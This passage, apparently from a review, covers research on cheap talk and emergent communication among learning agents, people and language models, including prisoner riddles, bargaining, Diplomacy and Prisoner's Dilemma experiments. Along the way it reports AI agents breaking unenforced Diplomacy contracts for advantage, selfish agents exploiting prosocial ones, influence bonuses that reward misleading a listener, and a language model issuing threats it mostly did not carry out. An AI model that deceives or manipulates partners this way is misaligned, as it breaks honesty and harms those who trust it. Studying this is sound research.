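Foerster and colleagues tested agents that all received the same reward, so none had a reason to lie. One test used a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room that contains only a light switch. The prisoner can flip the switch and can announce that everyone has visited the room. The agents could communicate only through the switch, and each received a reward of 1 if the announcement was true and −1 if it was false.

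The researchers compared ordinary trial and error with a method in which the sender's network passes a number directly into the receiver's network during training. When the receiver makes an error, the method calculates what small change to the number would have reduced the error and adjusts the sender. After training, the agents can send only single bits.

With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 games and did much better than agents that couldn't communicate. In the strategy the researchers examined, the switch recorded whether one or two prisoners had visited, starting on the third day. With four prisoners, agents that learned separately by trial and error did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. Although the game lasted at most ten days, each prisoner had 4^88,572 possible plans.

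In another test, each agent saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other agent's digit. They could exchange four useful bits, enough for 16 messages. The connected agents learned a binary code for the ten digits, while the agents that used trial and error failed. Learners can therefore fail to communicate even when their interests are identical, so a failure between selfish agents does not by itself show that their conflict of interest caused it.

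Connecting the agents means adjusting the sender to reduce the receiver's errors, even if the sender would earn more by misleading the receiver, so it doesn't show what selfish agents would do. Eccles and colleagues say that this method effectively models several agents as one.

### Testing whether anyone is listening

Agents can also appear to communicate when they do not. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two requirements for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on its observations or actions, and positive listening if a message from another agent changes its behaviour.

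Researchers trained pairs of agents to exchange messages and then play a game in which each player had two, four or eight actions. When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate in any game tested. If the players' interests partly agreed, each agent settled on a single action. Each could then adapt to the other's action, so a message would have added nothing. This is discouraging for the Stag Hunt, because Garrido-Merchán reports that noisy independent learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which both players choose the safe action.

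Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round, to make the other agent's action harder to predict. Now the messages did predict the speaker's next action. They measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between a speaker's message m and its action a:

Σ p(a, m) · log [p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))].

This measure is zero if messages and actions are unrelated. In games with two actions each, the agents scored about 0.20. For comparison, a speaker with two equally likely actions and two symbols would score about 0.19 if its symbol correctly predicted its action 80 per cent of the time.

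The researchers then changed the set-up in several ways:

| Set-up (two actions each) | Speaker consistency |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 |
| Every message replaced by a random one before it arrives | 0.198 |
| Messages never trained | 0.171 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 |

The score barely changed when messages could not reach the other agent, so the benefits of signalling do not explain it. The agents' messages varied with their actions because each agent's network used the same internal layers to choose both. Training had made those layers separate situations by which action to take, so even an untrained message output tended to produce different symbols for different actions.

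Listeners mostly ignored the messages. Changing the message had almost no effect on the listener's action in 89 per cent of the games with two actions and 99.9 per cent of those with eight. Both agents could see all the payoffs, and the messages added little to what the payoffs already revealed about the other agent's choice.

Agents can also earn high rewards without communicating. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which large enough networks memorised the environment and solved the task without using their language. To avoid wrongly crediting communication for high rewards, researchers can compare agents that have a channel with agents trained without one. Switching off the channel after training is a weaker test, because networks often perform badly on unfamiliar inputs, so silence may lower the reward even if the messages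 carried no information. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message while holding everything else fixed, and measuring how the listener's choice changes.

### Paying agents to speak and listen

Eccles and colleagues turned these tests into training goals. They gave speakers a bonus for sending messages that varied overall and depended on what the speaker had experienced, and gave listeners a bonus when messages changed the probabilities of the listeners' actions. Each bonus gives one agent a reason to use the channel even if the other agent doesn't use it yet.

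The bonuses don't reward useful communication. A speaker can earn one by reporting irrelevant facts, and most ways of responding to messages make a listener's choices worse, especially before the speaker has a good code. The researchers expected ordinary rewards to guide learning once the agents had started using the channel.

In one task, a speaker saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 messages to a listener, who saw another digit and had to name the sum of the two. Without messages, the listener could only guess the speaker's digit and would be right about one time in ten. In a second task, agents searched a grid for treasure. The bonuses made communication easier to learn in the first task. They made it more consistent in the second, and performance also improved.

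These agents shared a reward. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2019) also studied agents with individual rewards, in games such as one where apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many. Agents trained with a bonus for influence performed better in several settings. In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) describe the bonus for speakers as a measure of how much other agents' behaviour would change if the speaker fell silent.

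A speaker can earn a bonus for influence by misleading its listener, so the bonus doesn't specifically reward honesty. The bonus also makes messages directly affect what the agent is trained to maximise, so the result doesn't show that cheap talk would develop without it. A bonus for listening is even riskier with selfish partners, because an agent that learns to respond to every message is easier to exploit.

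### Bargaining between selfish agents

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested whether selfish agents would learn to use cheap talk. Two agents had to divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent had its own private value for each item, between 0 and 10. The agents took turns proposing a division or accepting the other's latest proposal, and both got nothing if they ran out of turns.

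With a fixed limit of ten turns, the first agent could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer, which the other had to accept or get nothing. The researchers therefore drew a new limit between 4 and 10 for each game.

The experiment compared two channels. In one, each agent saw the other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. In the other, the agents exchanged nonbinding strings of meaningless symbols. If the proposal channel was closed, an agent had to accept or refuse an offer it couldn't see. Some pairs were selfish and others were prosocial, meaning that each agent received the sum of both rewards. The table shows the average total reward as a share of the maximum possible.

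| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The symbols did not help selfish agents, who mostly repeated a single symbol and took turns claiming every item. Prosocial agents used the symbols to share information, with one becoming the speaker and the other the listener. A separate network could identify the speaker's private values from the messages and the item pool 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent by chance.

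Cao and colleagues conclude that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It compared prosocial agents, which had identical rewards, with selfish agents, whose interests conflicted substantially, and tested nothing in between. Selfish agents did negotiate well when they could see proposals, but the proposals were binding, unlike ordinary talk. Communication raised the prosocial agents' total reward by only four percentage points, since they already did well without it.

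The researchers also trained a selfish agent in a community of ten agents, some selfish and some prosocial, then tested it against the prosocial ones. When the agents could communicate only through symbols, the selfish agent got 97 to 100 per cent of what it valued in the pool. The prosocial agents' generosity worked well among themselves but allowed the selfish agent to exploit them.

### Partial conflict

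In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) varied the degree of conflict. Their game resembles Crawford and Sobel's but takes place on a circle. The sender knows the location of a target, and the receiver picks a point. A fixed angle separates the two agents' ideal points.

Suppose each agent's loss is the angle, in degrees, between the chosen point and its own ideal point. Without information, each loses 90 on average. If the sender is honest and the receiver picks its own ideal point, the receiver loses nothing and the sender's loss is the angle between the two ideal points. Both therefore gain from honesty if that angle is below 90 degrees. At 180 degrees, the two losses always add up to 180, so one agent can gain only at the other's expense.

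Noukhovitch and colleagues found that agents with partly conflicting interests learned to communicate when trained with standard learning methods, and that they communicated more when their interests were closer. They also distinguished communication from manipulation, in which one agent uses the channel to gain at the other's expense. A test for positive listening cannot distinguish the two, because the receiver responds to the messages in both cases.

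They also returned to the bargaining game but could not reproduce the cheap-talk result of Cao and colleagues, so the exact figures above deserve some caution. When they changed how a negotiation ends, selfish agents learned to communicate. The earlier failure therefore depended on details of the game rather than a general inability of selfish agents to learn to communicate.

### How much selfish learners reveal

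Theorists have not worked out all the equilibria of the game on a circle, so there is no benchmark for how much the agents should have communicated. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, used Crawford and Sobel's original game, whose best equilibrium is known.

The sender sees a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and sends one of six messages. The receiver then chooses one of eleven numbers from 0 to 1. The payoffs are as before, so the receiver wants to match θ and the sender wants the receiver to choose θ + b.

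The learners are much simpler than neural networks. For each value of θ, the sender keeps an estimate Q of the payoff from each message. For each message, the receiver keeps an estimate of the payoff from each choice. After each round, each agent moves the estimate it used a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. For example, an estimate of −0.10 becomes −0.092 after a payoff of −0.02.

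An agent picks each option with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is its estimate of the option's value and τ starts at 0.1 and shrinks slowly. Suppose two options have estimates of −0.02 and −0.12. At first, the agent picks the better one about 2.7 times as often. After about 460,000 rounds, τ has fallen to 0.01, and the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. So the agents explore a lot early on and very little later. They remember earlier rounds only through their estimates, so they can't reward honesty or punish lies.

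In equilibrium, the sender again groups neighbouring values of θ together. With only six values, the best equilibrium for each level of bias is easy to work out. A boundary between a lower group of k₁ values and an upper group of k₂ is stable if

(b − 0.1)/0.05 ≤ k₂ − k₁ ≤ (b + 0.1)/0.05.

If b is just above 0.1, each group must have at least one more value than the group below it, and groups of one, two and three use up all six values.

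| Bias b | Groups in the best equilibrium | Share of the uncertainty removed | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Every value separate | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 56% | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 36% | 0.037 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0; 0.2 to 1 | 25% | 0.067 |
| Above 0.3 | No information | 0% | 0.117 |

Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. The agents' behavior stabilized in every simulation, usually within a million rounds, and in most simulations they reached a Nash equilibrium almost exactly. In the rest, an agent could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best response.

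The agents communicated whenever an informative equilibrium existed, and they revealed less as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the best equilibrium or the next best. So simple selfish learners can find a code about as informative as the theory allows, without shared rewards or bonuses.

The agents did worse at small biases, where the theory allows the most informative communication. The sender could reveal θ exactly at any bias up to 0.1, but the agents did so only when the bias was almost zero. By a bias of about 0.05, they had dropped to the three-group equilibrium, which is the best available when the bias is just above 0.1. Their messages then removed only 56 per cent of the uncertainty about θ.

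Condorelli and Furlan suggest that the agents move to a less informative equilibrium when the sender becomes nearly indifferent between the two. But averaged over all values of θ, the sender's loss in each equilibrium is the receiver's loss plus b², so the gap between the two does not depend on b. The sender's incentive to use the right message for a particular value, however, shrinks as b grows. At b = 0.02, a fully honest sender loses 0.0004 and would lose 0.0324 by naming the next value up. At b = 0.09, these losses are 0.0081 and 0.0121. A learner that is still experimenting may easily miss such a small difference, which would also explain why longer exploration brought the agents closer to the best equilibrium.

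The simulations also support the argument that a larger set of messages does not make up for a conflict of interest. Giving the sender nine messages slowed learning but had no noticeable effect on the outcome. With only three messages, the agents tended to reach the most informative equilibrium that three messages allow.

The main findings held with three or nine values of θ and with other ways of measuring losses. In one variation, where low values of θ were more likely than high ones, the receiver did worse than it would have by ignoring the messages, while the sender did better than under babbling. The receiver can't do worse than that in an exact equilibrium, because it can always ignore the messages. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for the result, but they suspect it arises because the receiver sometimes has several equally good choices.

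These learners had an easier task than the agents in the bargaining game. They sent a single symbol, got their reward immediately, and could try every combination of value, message and response many times. They also had nothing to communicate except the sender's information. The result therefore shows that selfish learners can find an informative equilibrium in a small game, but not that they will in a large one.

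### Codes that only one partner understands

Even a successful code may be useless with a new partner. In the bargaining experiment, one community of prosocial agents learned to use the symbols, with five of them bargaining with the same partner. Each pair largely developed its own code. When Cao and colleagues compared how often the pairs used different combinations of symbols, they found correlations only between about −0.2 and 0.3.

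Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) also report in their survey, *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, that protocols learned for one task tend to fail when the task or the partners change. They give this as one reason researchers have turned to agents built on language models, which share a language from the start.

With a shared language, agents don't have to invent a code, which many of the earlier agents failed to do even when their interests agreed. But a selfish sender in Crawford and Sobel's game would still want to exaggerate, because its interests would still conflict with the receiver's.

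### Agreements, punishment and mediators

*Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022) goes beyond talk by borrowing from games in which a leader publicly commits to a strategy. Agents took turns leading by announcing a preference, to which the other agent responded. The agents cared about two objectives, such as speed and cost, and judged a strategy by its average result on both.

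In one of their examples, both agents score 10 on the first objective and 2 on the second if both choose A. The scores are reversed if both choose B, and all are zero if the choices differ. Each agent's payoff is the product of its average scores on the two objectives. Always choosing A gives 10 × 2 = 20, while alternating between A and B gives 6 × 6 = 36. Alternation coordinates the agents' choices, as the public coin does in Chicken. In the experiments, self-interested agents that took turns leading sometimes learned to alternate in this way. When agents could also choose whether to communicate, both cooperative and self-interested agents learned to communicate.

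János Kramár and colleagues (2022) studied broken agreements in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and move simultaneously, so players discover an ally's betrayal only after moving. The researchers gave trained agents a procedure for agreeing on contracts that restricted their moves, for example by ruling out attacks on each other. These agents did better than agents that could not make such agreements.

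Nothing in the game enforced the contracts. Agents that agreed to a contract and then broke it whenever this seemed profitable gained an advantage over agents that kept their word. The researchers then introduced agents that responded to a breach by trying to hurt whoever broke the contract for the rest of the game. This greatly reduced the advantage of breaking agreements, and communication became mostly truthful.

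This fits the theory of repeated games, but the researchers built the agents to be willing to punish. An agent that cared only about winning might prefer to forgive, since fighting a deviator uses moves that could improve its own position. The experiment shows that punishment can get agents to keep their agreements, but not that selfish learners would start punishing on their own.

In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dmitry Ivanov and colleagues (2023) trained a mediator alongside the agents. As in Tennenholtz's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator acts for any agent that signs up, but here it has to learn how to act. The researchers trained it to maximise the agents' total reward, subject to constraints that encourage them to sign up.

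The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the constraints matter. Suppose one player signs up and the other defects independently. If the mediator cooperates for the player who signed up, the total payoff is 0 + 5 = 5, and if it defects, the total is 1 + 1 = 2. A mediator that maximized only the total would therefore cooperate, and players would do better to defect than to sign up.

Let q be the probability that the mediator cooperates for a lone signer. A player who refuses to sign and defects against a signer gets 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. This is no more than 3 if q is at most 1/2, so such a mediator can still keep both players signed up. Getting them to sign is harder. Against a defector, a lone signer gets 1 − q, but could get 1 by defecting without signing. Unless q is zero, the first player to sign therefore loses by it, and learners that start out defecting may never discover what happens when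 both sign.

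## Experiments with people

Psychologists and economists studied communication between people long before anyone trained artificial agents to communicate. In a typical experiment, anonymous volunteers play a game for money over ten or twenty rounds. They often change partners between rounds, so they can learn how people in general behave but can hardly build a reputation. Only some of the volunteers can send messages before they act.

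The human players already share a language, so the experiments test whether they believe each other and keep their word, not whether they can invent a code.

### Messages in coordination games

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared one-way and two-way messages in a version of the Stag Hunt. Each player got 1,000 points if both took the risk, 800 for playing safe whatever the other did, and nothing for taking the risk alone. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pair reached the better outcome without messages. Pairs reached it 53 per cent of the time when one player could announce an intention, and 90 per cent when both could.

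Players who couldn't talk did not improve with experience. They reached the better outcome 10 per cent of the time in the first 11 rounds, and less often after that. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025) found that pairs hunted stag together more often as the trials went on, but only if they could communicate.

Two-way messages work less well when the players prefer different equilibria. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same action, but each has a different favourite. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) found that messages significantly increased equilibrium play, and that one-way messages worked better than two-way ones. When only one player speaks, that player can name a favourite and the other will go along with it, but if both speak at once, they may each name their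 own.

Clark and colleagues tested a Stag Hunt to which Aumann's argument against promises applies. Players earned 1,000 points each for taking the risk together, 700 each for playing safe together, and 900 for playing safe against a risk-taker. When both players could send messages, they announced the risky action 81 per cent of the time but took it only 42 per cent of the time. Without messages, they took it 19 per cent of the time. Clark and colleagues also repeated the 1992 Stag Hunt, to which Aumann's argument does not apply because playing safe always earned 800 points. Players took the risk 77 per cent of the time in that game.

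The two games also differ in how much trust they require, so this is weaker evidence for Aumann than it looks. A player should take the risk only if the partner's chance of doing so is above 4/5 in the 1992 game and above 7/8 in the other. Honest messages can also coordinate people on the worse equilibrium. In a third game, Clark and colleagues gave players a clear incentive to be truthful. McDaniel (2011) notes in *Coordination in games with incomplete information* that this did not help them reach the better outcome, because many used their messages to settle on the safe one. Players took the risk only about 30 per cent of the time.

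### Whether the message or the action comes first

Charness tested Aumann's argument on 252 people in Barcelona, using one-way messages. Each speaker marked an intended action on a slip of paper, which an experimenter carried to the listener. In some sessions, speakers chose their action after marking the slip. In others, they had to commit to an action first, and everyone knew this. Charness also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma to check whether people kept their word simply because they had put it in writing.

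| Game and order | Speaker announced the cooperative action | Announcement was true | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, no messages | – | – | 16% |
| Stag Hunt, message first | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag Hunt, action first | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, message first | 79% | 10% | 2% |

The first two rows combine three versions of the Stag Hunt, in which the trust required ranged from 2/3 to 7/8. With messages, results hardly differed between the versions.

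When the message came first in the Stag Hunt, Aumann's prediction failed badly. Nearly everyone promised to take the risk, and nearly all of them did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most speakers promised to cooperate and then defected, and most listeners expected them to. Since people were willing to lie when lying earned them more, their honesty in the Stag Hunt was at least partly self-interested.

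In the sessions where the action came first, results differed widely between groups. Players met only others in their own group of six. In two of the six groups, almost everyone took the risk, in two almost everyone soon played safe, and the other two were still mixed after ten rounds. In one group, only 3 of the 46 messages claiming that the sender had taken the risk were true. In another, all 60 were true. This is the pattern to expect if both trust and distrust can sustain themselves among learners, and early experience determines which one a group develops.

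With only six groups, a conservative statistical test found no significant difference between these sessions and those without messages, but it did find one between these sessions and those in which the message came first. Farrell was therefore right that the order matters.

It is less clear why Clark and colleagues found so much less cooperation. When Charness used the same payoffs in Barcelona with one-way messages, both players took the risk 84 per cent of the time, so the payoffs alone cannot explain the difference. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that people may trust a written slip more than a computer message, or that the two groups of students may have expected different things of their partners.

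McDaniel added private information. Pairs played together for 16 rounds, and in each round the payoffs formed either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. One player knew which, while the other had only a hint that was right 70 per cent of the time. The informed player could announce an intention. Messages benefited the informed player only when the Stag Hunt was the less risky of the two versions tested. In that version, cooperating was worthwhile if the partner's chance of cooperating was above 2/5, compared with 2/3 in the riskier one. But a promise was also self-signalling only in the less risky version, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from that of credibility.

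### Talk in social dilemmas

Across the wider literature, talk usually helps people cooperate, although standard theory predicts that it will have no effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it had almost none in Charness's sessions. Much of this research uses public goods games, which are like a Prisoner's Dilemma for a group. For example, four people each get 10 points and decide how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each point contributed returns half a point to the contributor but two points to the group. A selfish player contributes nothing, though everyone would double their points if all contributed everything.

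*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation. On average, communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups. It did not differ significantly between people who talked only before a repeated game and those who also talked during it.

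*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), a much larger analysis covering six decades of experiments on Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games, found a smaller effect. Its *Supplementary Information* gives an average of d = 0.46 for communication, from 191 comparisons in 76 studies. On the same bell-curve assumption, the average person who could talk was more cooperative than about 68 per cent of those who couldn't. Letting players reward each other had the same average effect (0.46), and letting them punish each other had a larger one (0.60).

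The new average equals Balliet's earlier figure for written messages alone, so part of the decline may reflect a shift from talking in person to typing, although the two analyses also selected their studies differently. Two statistical tests found no significant evidence that journals had favoured positive results on communication.

The effect varies widely around this average. The estimated range of plausible effects in a new study is −0.69 to 1.62, so in some settings talk may do nothing or even reduce cooperation.

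Talk helped more when the players' interests conflicted more. Jin and colleagues measured conflict with an index that divides the gain from mutual cooperation by the gap between the best and worst payoffs, so lower values mean more conflict. For the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the index is (3 − 1)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. In the 79 comparisons where they could calculate the index, d was about 0.1 higher for each 0.1 decrease in the index. This may be because people already cooperate more when conflict is mild, so talk has less room to increase cooperation.

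By this measure, communication should have had a good chance of helping in Charness's Prisoner's Dilemma, which has an index of only 0.18. But his players could send only one pre-printed sentence, and only in one direction. Across the studies that Jin and colleagues compared, cooperation was clearly higher with two-way communication than with one-way communication, and no higher with one-way communication than with none. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than experiments that vary only the type of communication, because the studies differ in many other ways.

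### Why people keep promises that cost them money

The proof that talk cannot support cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma assumes that players care only about the payoffs in the table. If breaking a promise to a trusting partner makes a player feel bad, and the feeling outweighs the 2 points gained, keeping the promise becomes the best response. For two such players, the game is a Stag Hunt, and their promises are self-committing. The experiments show that people care about more than money, so the results don't refute the proof.

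Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, proposed guilt aversion, a dislike of letting others down. They tested it with a one-shot game between two people, A and B:

1. A chooses whether to form a partnership. If not, each gets $5.
2. If A does, B chooses whether to roll a die. If B doesn't roll, B gets $14 and A gets nothing.
3. If B rolls, B gets $10, and A gets $12 unless the die shows a one, in which case A gets nothing.

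A selfish B would not roll, so A should refuse the partnership, even though each could expect $10 if B rolled. The die also partly hides B's choice, because an A who gets nothing can't tell whether B cheated or was unlucky.

Suppose B thinks that A expects B to roll with probability τ. By not rolling, B disappoints A by 10τ dollars. If each dollar of disappointment costs B an amount γ in guilt, B rolls when

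14 − 10γτ < 10, which means γτ > 0.4.

If B thinks A's trust is 0.4, B rolls only if γ is above 1. If B thinks it is 0.8, a γ above 0.5 is enough. A promise can therefore work by raising A's trust, which makes B feel worse about cheating if B knows that A's trust has risen.

In some sessions, B could write A a message in B's own words. Afterwards, Charness and Dufwenberg paid participants for accurate guesses about each other's choices and expectations, which let them estimate τ. Promises greatly increased cooperation, and the results with and without messages supported guilt aversion. But a link between B's guess and B's behaviour does not prove that the guess caused the behaviour, because people who plan to roll may assume that others expect it of them.

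Worry about the experimenters' opinion does not explain why participants behaved well. The experimenters could see participants' choices in the original experiment, but *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that a repeat under a double-blind procedure gave statistically indistinguishable results.

In *Why do people keep their promises*, Vanberg (2008) designed an experiment to separate guilt about disappointing others' expectations from a wish to keep one's word. He found that changes in expectations could not account for the effect of promises and concluded that people value keeping a promise for its own sake.

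Ismayilov separated the two explanations by using the same partnership game with messages that did not always arrive. An undelivered promise cannot change what A expects. The table shows how often B was trustworthy:

| | Message delivered | Message not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| B made no promise | 45% | 11% |
| B made a promise | 59% | 39% |

Even when A never received the message, Bs who had made a promise were trustworthy 28 percentage points more often than those who had not. Ismayilov takes this as support for the idea that a promise commits the person who makes it. However, Bs chose whether to make a promise, and trustworthy people may be more likely to make one, which may explain some of the difference.

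Delivering B's message also raised trustworthiness when it contained no promise, from 11 to 45 per cent. A wish to keep one's word can't explain this increase, because these Bs had made no promise. Guilt aversion can explain it if B thinks that any friendly message raises A's hopes. Another possible explanation is group identity, the idea that talking makes people feel they belong together and care more about each other's welfare.

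Promises probably contribute more than group identity to the effect of group discussion. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), cited in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), attribute this effect largely to commitments that people make and then keep.

How people make a promise also matters. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg replaced the messages B could write freely with a single ready-made promise that B could send or withhold. People then behaved much as they did without messages. If they only disliked breaking their word, the ready-made promise should have worked nearly as well as one they wrote themselves. The result mainly supported guilt aversion, though there was also some evidence that people dislike lying.

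No single explanation fits all these results. A bare announcement seems to be enough when the speaker would profit from following through on it, as in the Stag Hunt. When keeping a promise costs money, people seem to need a more personal exchange before they feel bound by it.

### Repeated games with mistakes

In a repeated game, talk only has to help the players choose a cooperative equilibrium. Mistakes make this harder, because one player may take the other's accidental defection for a deliberate one.

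Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) studied whether communication supports cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. In every round, there was a 10 per cent chance that each player's choice would be shown to the other player as its opposite, which also changed the other player's payoff. Anwar and Georgalos used the data to calculate cooperation rates for the sessions in which both players saw the same signals. Players cooperated 26 per cent of the time without communication, 79 per cent when they could chat before the first round, and 90 per cent when they could chat before every round.

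Most of the gain therefore came from a single conversation, but continued talk added another 11 percentage points. Dvorak and Fehrler attribute this further gain to players' ability to exchange proposals and return to agreements they had left incomplete. They estimated that nearly all players who could chat in every round used lenient, forgiving strategies, which don't punish every defection and allow cooperation to resume. In theory, letting players talk their way out of punishments can undermine cooperation, but it did not do so here.

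The form of communication matters in repeated games too. Anwar and Georgalos mention a 2013 experiment by Camera, Casari and Bigoni in which structured promises between strangers did not increase cooperation, even though the promises were binding. Players could observe only how their group as a whole had behaved.

### Playing against a language model

Between March and June 2026, Anwar and Georgalos tested whether talk still supports cooperation when people know that their partner is a machine. At two British universities, 234 participants played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. Most played against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, and the rest played against each other. In each round, each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. Each game again had an 80 per cent chance of continuing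 after every round, but players now saw each other's choices without error. The model began each game with no memory of earlier ones.

| Partner and chat | Participant cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Model, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| Model, chat before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| Model, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 76% | 69% |

Communication still increased cooperation when people played with the model, and a single conversation was enough to produce the effect. The increase came from the people, since the model cooperated in the first round of roughly 90% or more of games, with or without chat. When cooperation broke down in games without chat, the participant had almost always defected first.

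These early defections usually earned fewer points than cooperating would have, because the model mostly copied its partner's last move. In a game of five rounds, the average length, cooperating throughout with such a partner earns 150 points, while always defecting earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. The researchers estimated that about 40 per cent of participants followed a strategy of always defecting when they couldn't chat, and almost none did when they could. Talk therefore helped people find the reply that earned the most points, as it does in the Stag Hunt.

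Participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Earlier studies had found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, most clearly in one-shot games without communication. This experiment found no such gap when participants could talk. It did not include pairs of people who couldn't chat, so it can't show whether talking makes more difference with a machine than with a person.

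Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants kept 94 to 98 per cent of their conditional promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. However, these figures combine statements by participants with statements by the model, which made nearly all of them. In the sessions with chat before every round, the coding of the messages implies that about 560 chat turns contained threats, and that participants wrote only about 14 of those turns. The finding that threats were often empty is therefore mainly about the model.

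The comparison between chat and no chat also has a weakness, because the sessions without chat took place in Birmingham and those with chat against the model took place in Lancaster. Anwar and Georgalos consider the two groups of students similar, and a difference of 35 percentage points is probably too large for location to explain.

Experience partly substituted for chat. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three, as people learned how the model played. With a single chat before the first round, the share was 45 percentage points higher in the early games and 30 points higher in the later ones. Seven games are too few to tell whether the remaining gap would have closed.

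## Experiments with language models

Language models start a game with a shared language and with habits learned from their training text. That text contains many promises, negotiations and explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that cooperates in the first round may be repeating a pattern from it without having compared the payoffs.

Language models learn in two ways in these experiments. Usually the researchers don't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model adapts only because each prompt includes a record of earlier rounds, and it begins the next game with no memory of the last. In a few experiments the researchers train the weights by rewarding the model for its payoffs. The no-regret theorems guarantee nothing about either kind of learner.

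### Adding a channel

The simplest experiments compare groups that can send messages with groups that can't. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) ran a pilot study of a four-player Stag Hunt with a channel for one-word messages. Groups of four different models never cooperated without messages and cooperated 96.7 per cent of the time with them. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, messages raised the rate from 52.2 to 100 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also went from never cooperating to always cooperating.

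One word is enough because it already has the same meaning for every model, and the players only have to settle on an existing equilibrium of the game.

Madmoun and Lahlou got a more awkward result in a ten-round public goods game in which four players could also pay to punish each other. They multiplied the common pot by either 1.6 or 4 and divided it equally among the players.

| Multiplier | Messages | Share contributed | Average payoff |
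|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With the lower multiplier, talk raised contributions but cut payoffs by almost a third. Every token in the pot adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, so the loss must have come from punishment rather than the extra contributions. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

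With the higher multiplier, every player contributed everything, but there was no longer a dilemma. Each token a player contributes returns 4/4 = 1 token to that player, so the player loses nothing by contributing. With a multiplier of 1.6, each token returns only 0.4.

Longer conversations help in bargaining. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compared pairs of models that talked over several turns with pairs that submitted their proposed allocations in silence. Talking raised joint efficiency from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent when the agents' goals conflicted most, and from 56.8 to 87.2 per cent when their goals were fully compatible. Some of this gain came from better coordination, since silent agents did badly even when their goals were fully compatible. Talking agents with compatible goals still missed the best joint outcome in about 30 per cent of rounds.

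### Whether the words matter

An added message also lengthens the prompt, and almost any change in a prompt can alter a language model's behavior. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tried to separate the effect of communication from the effect of changing the prompt. The study used four small open models, Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models formed 19,200 pairs, and each pair played one game for ten rounds. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, Chicken (called Snowdrift in the paper), the Stag Hunt, and Harmony, in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. In half the pairs, both players wrote one sentence before each round, and neither saw the other's sentence until both had finished.

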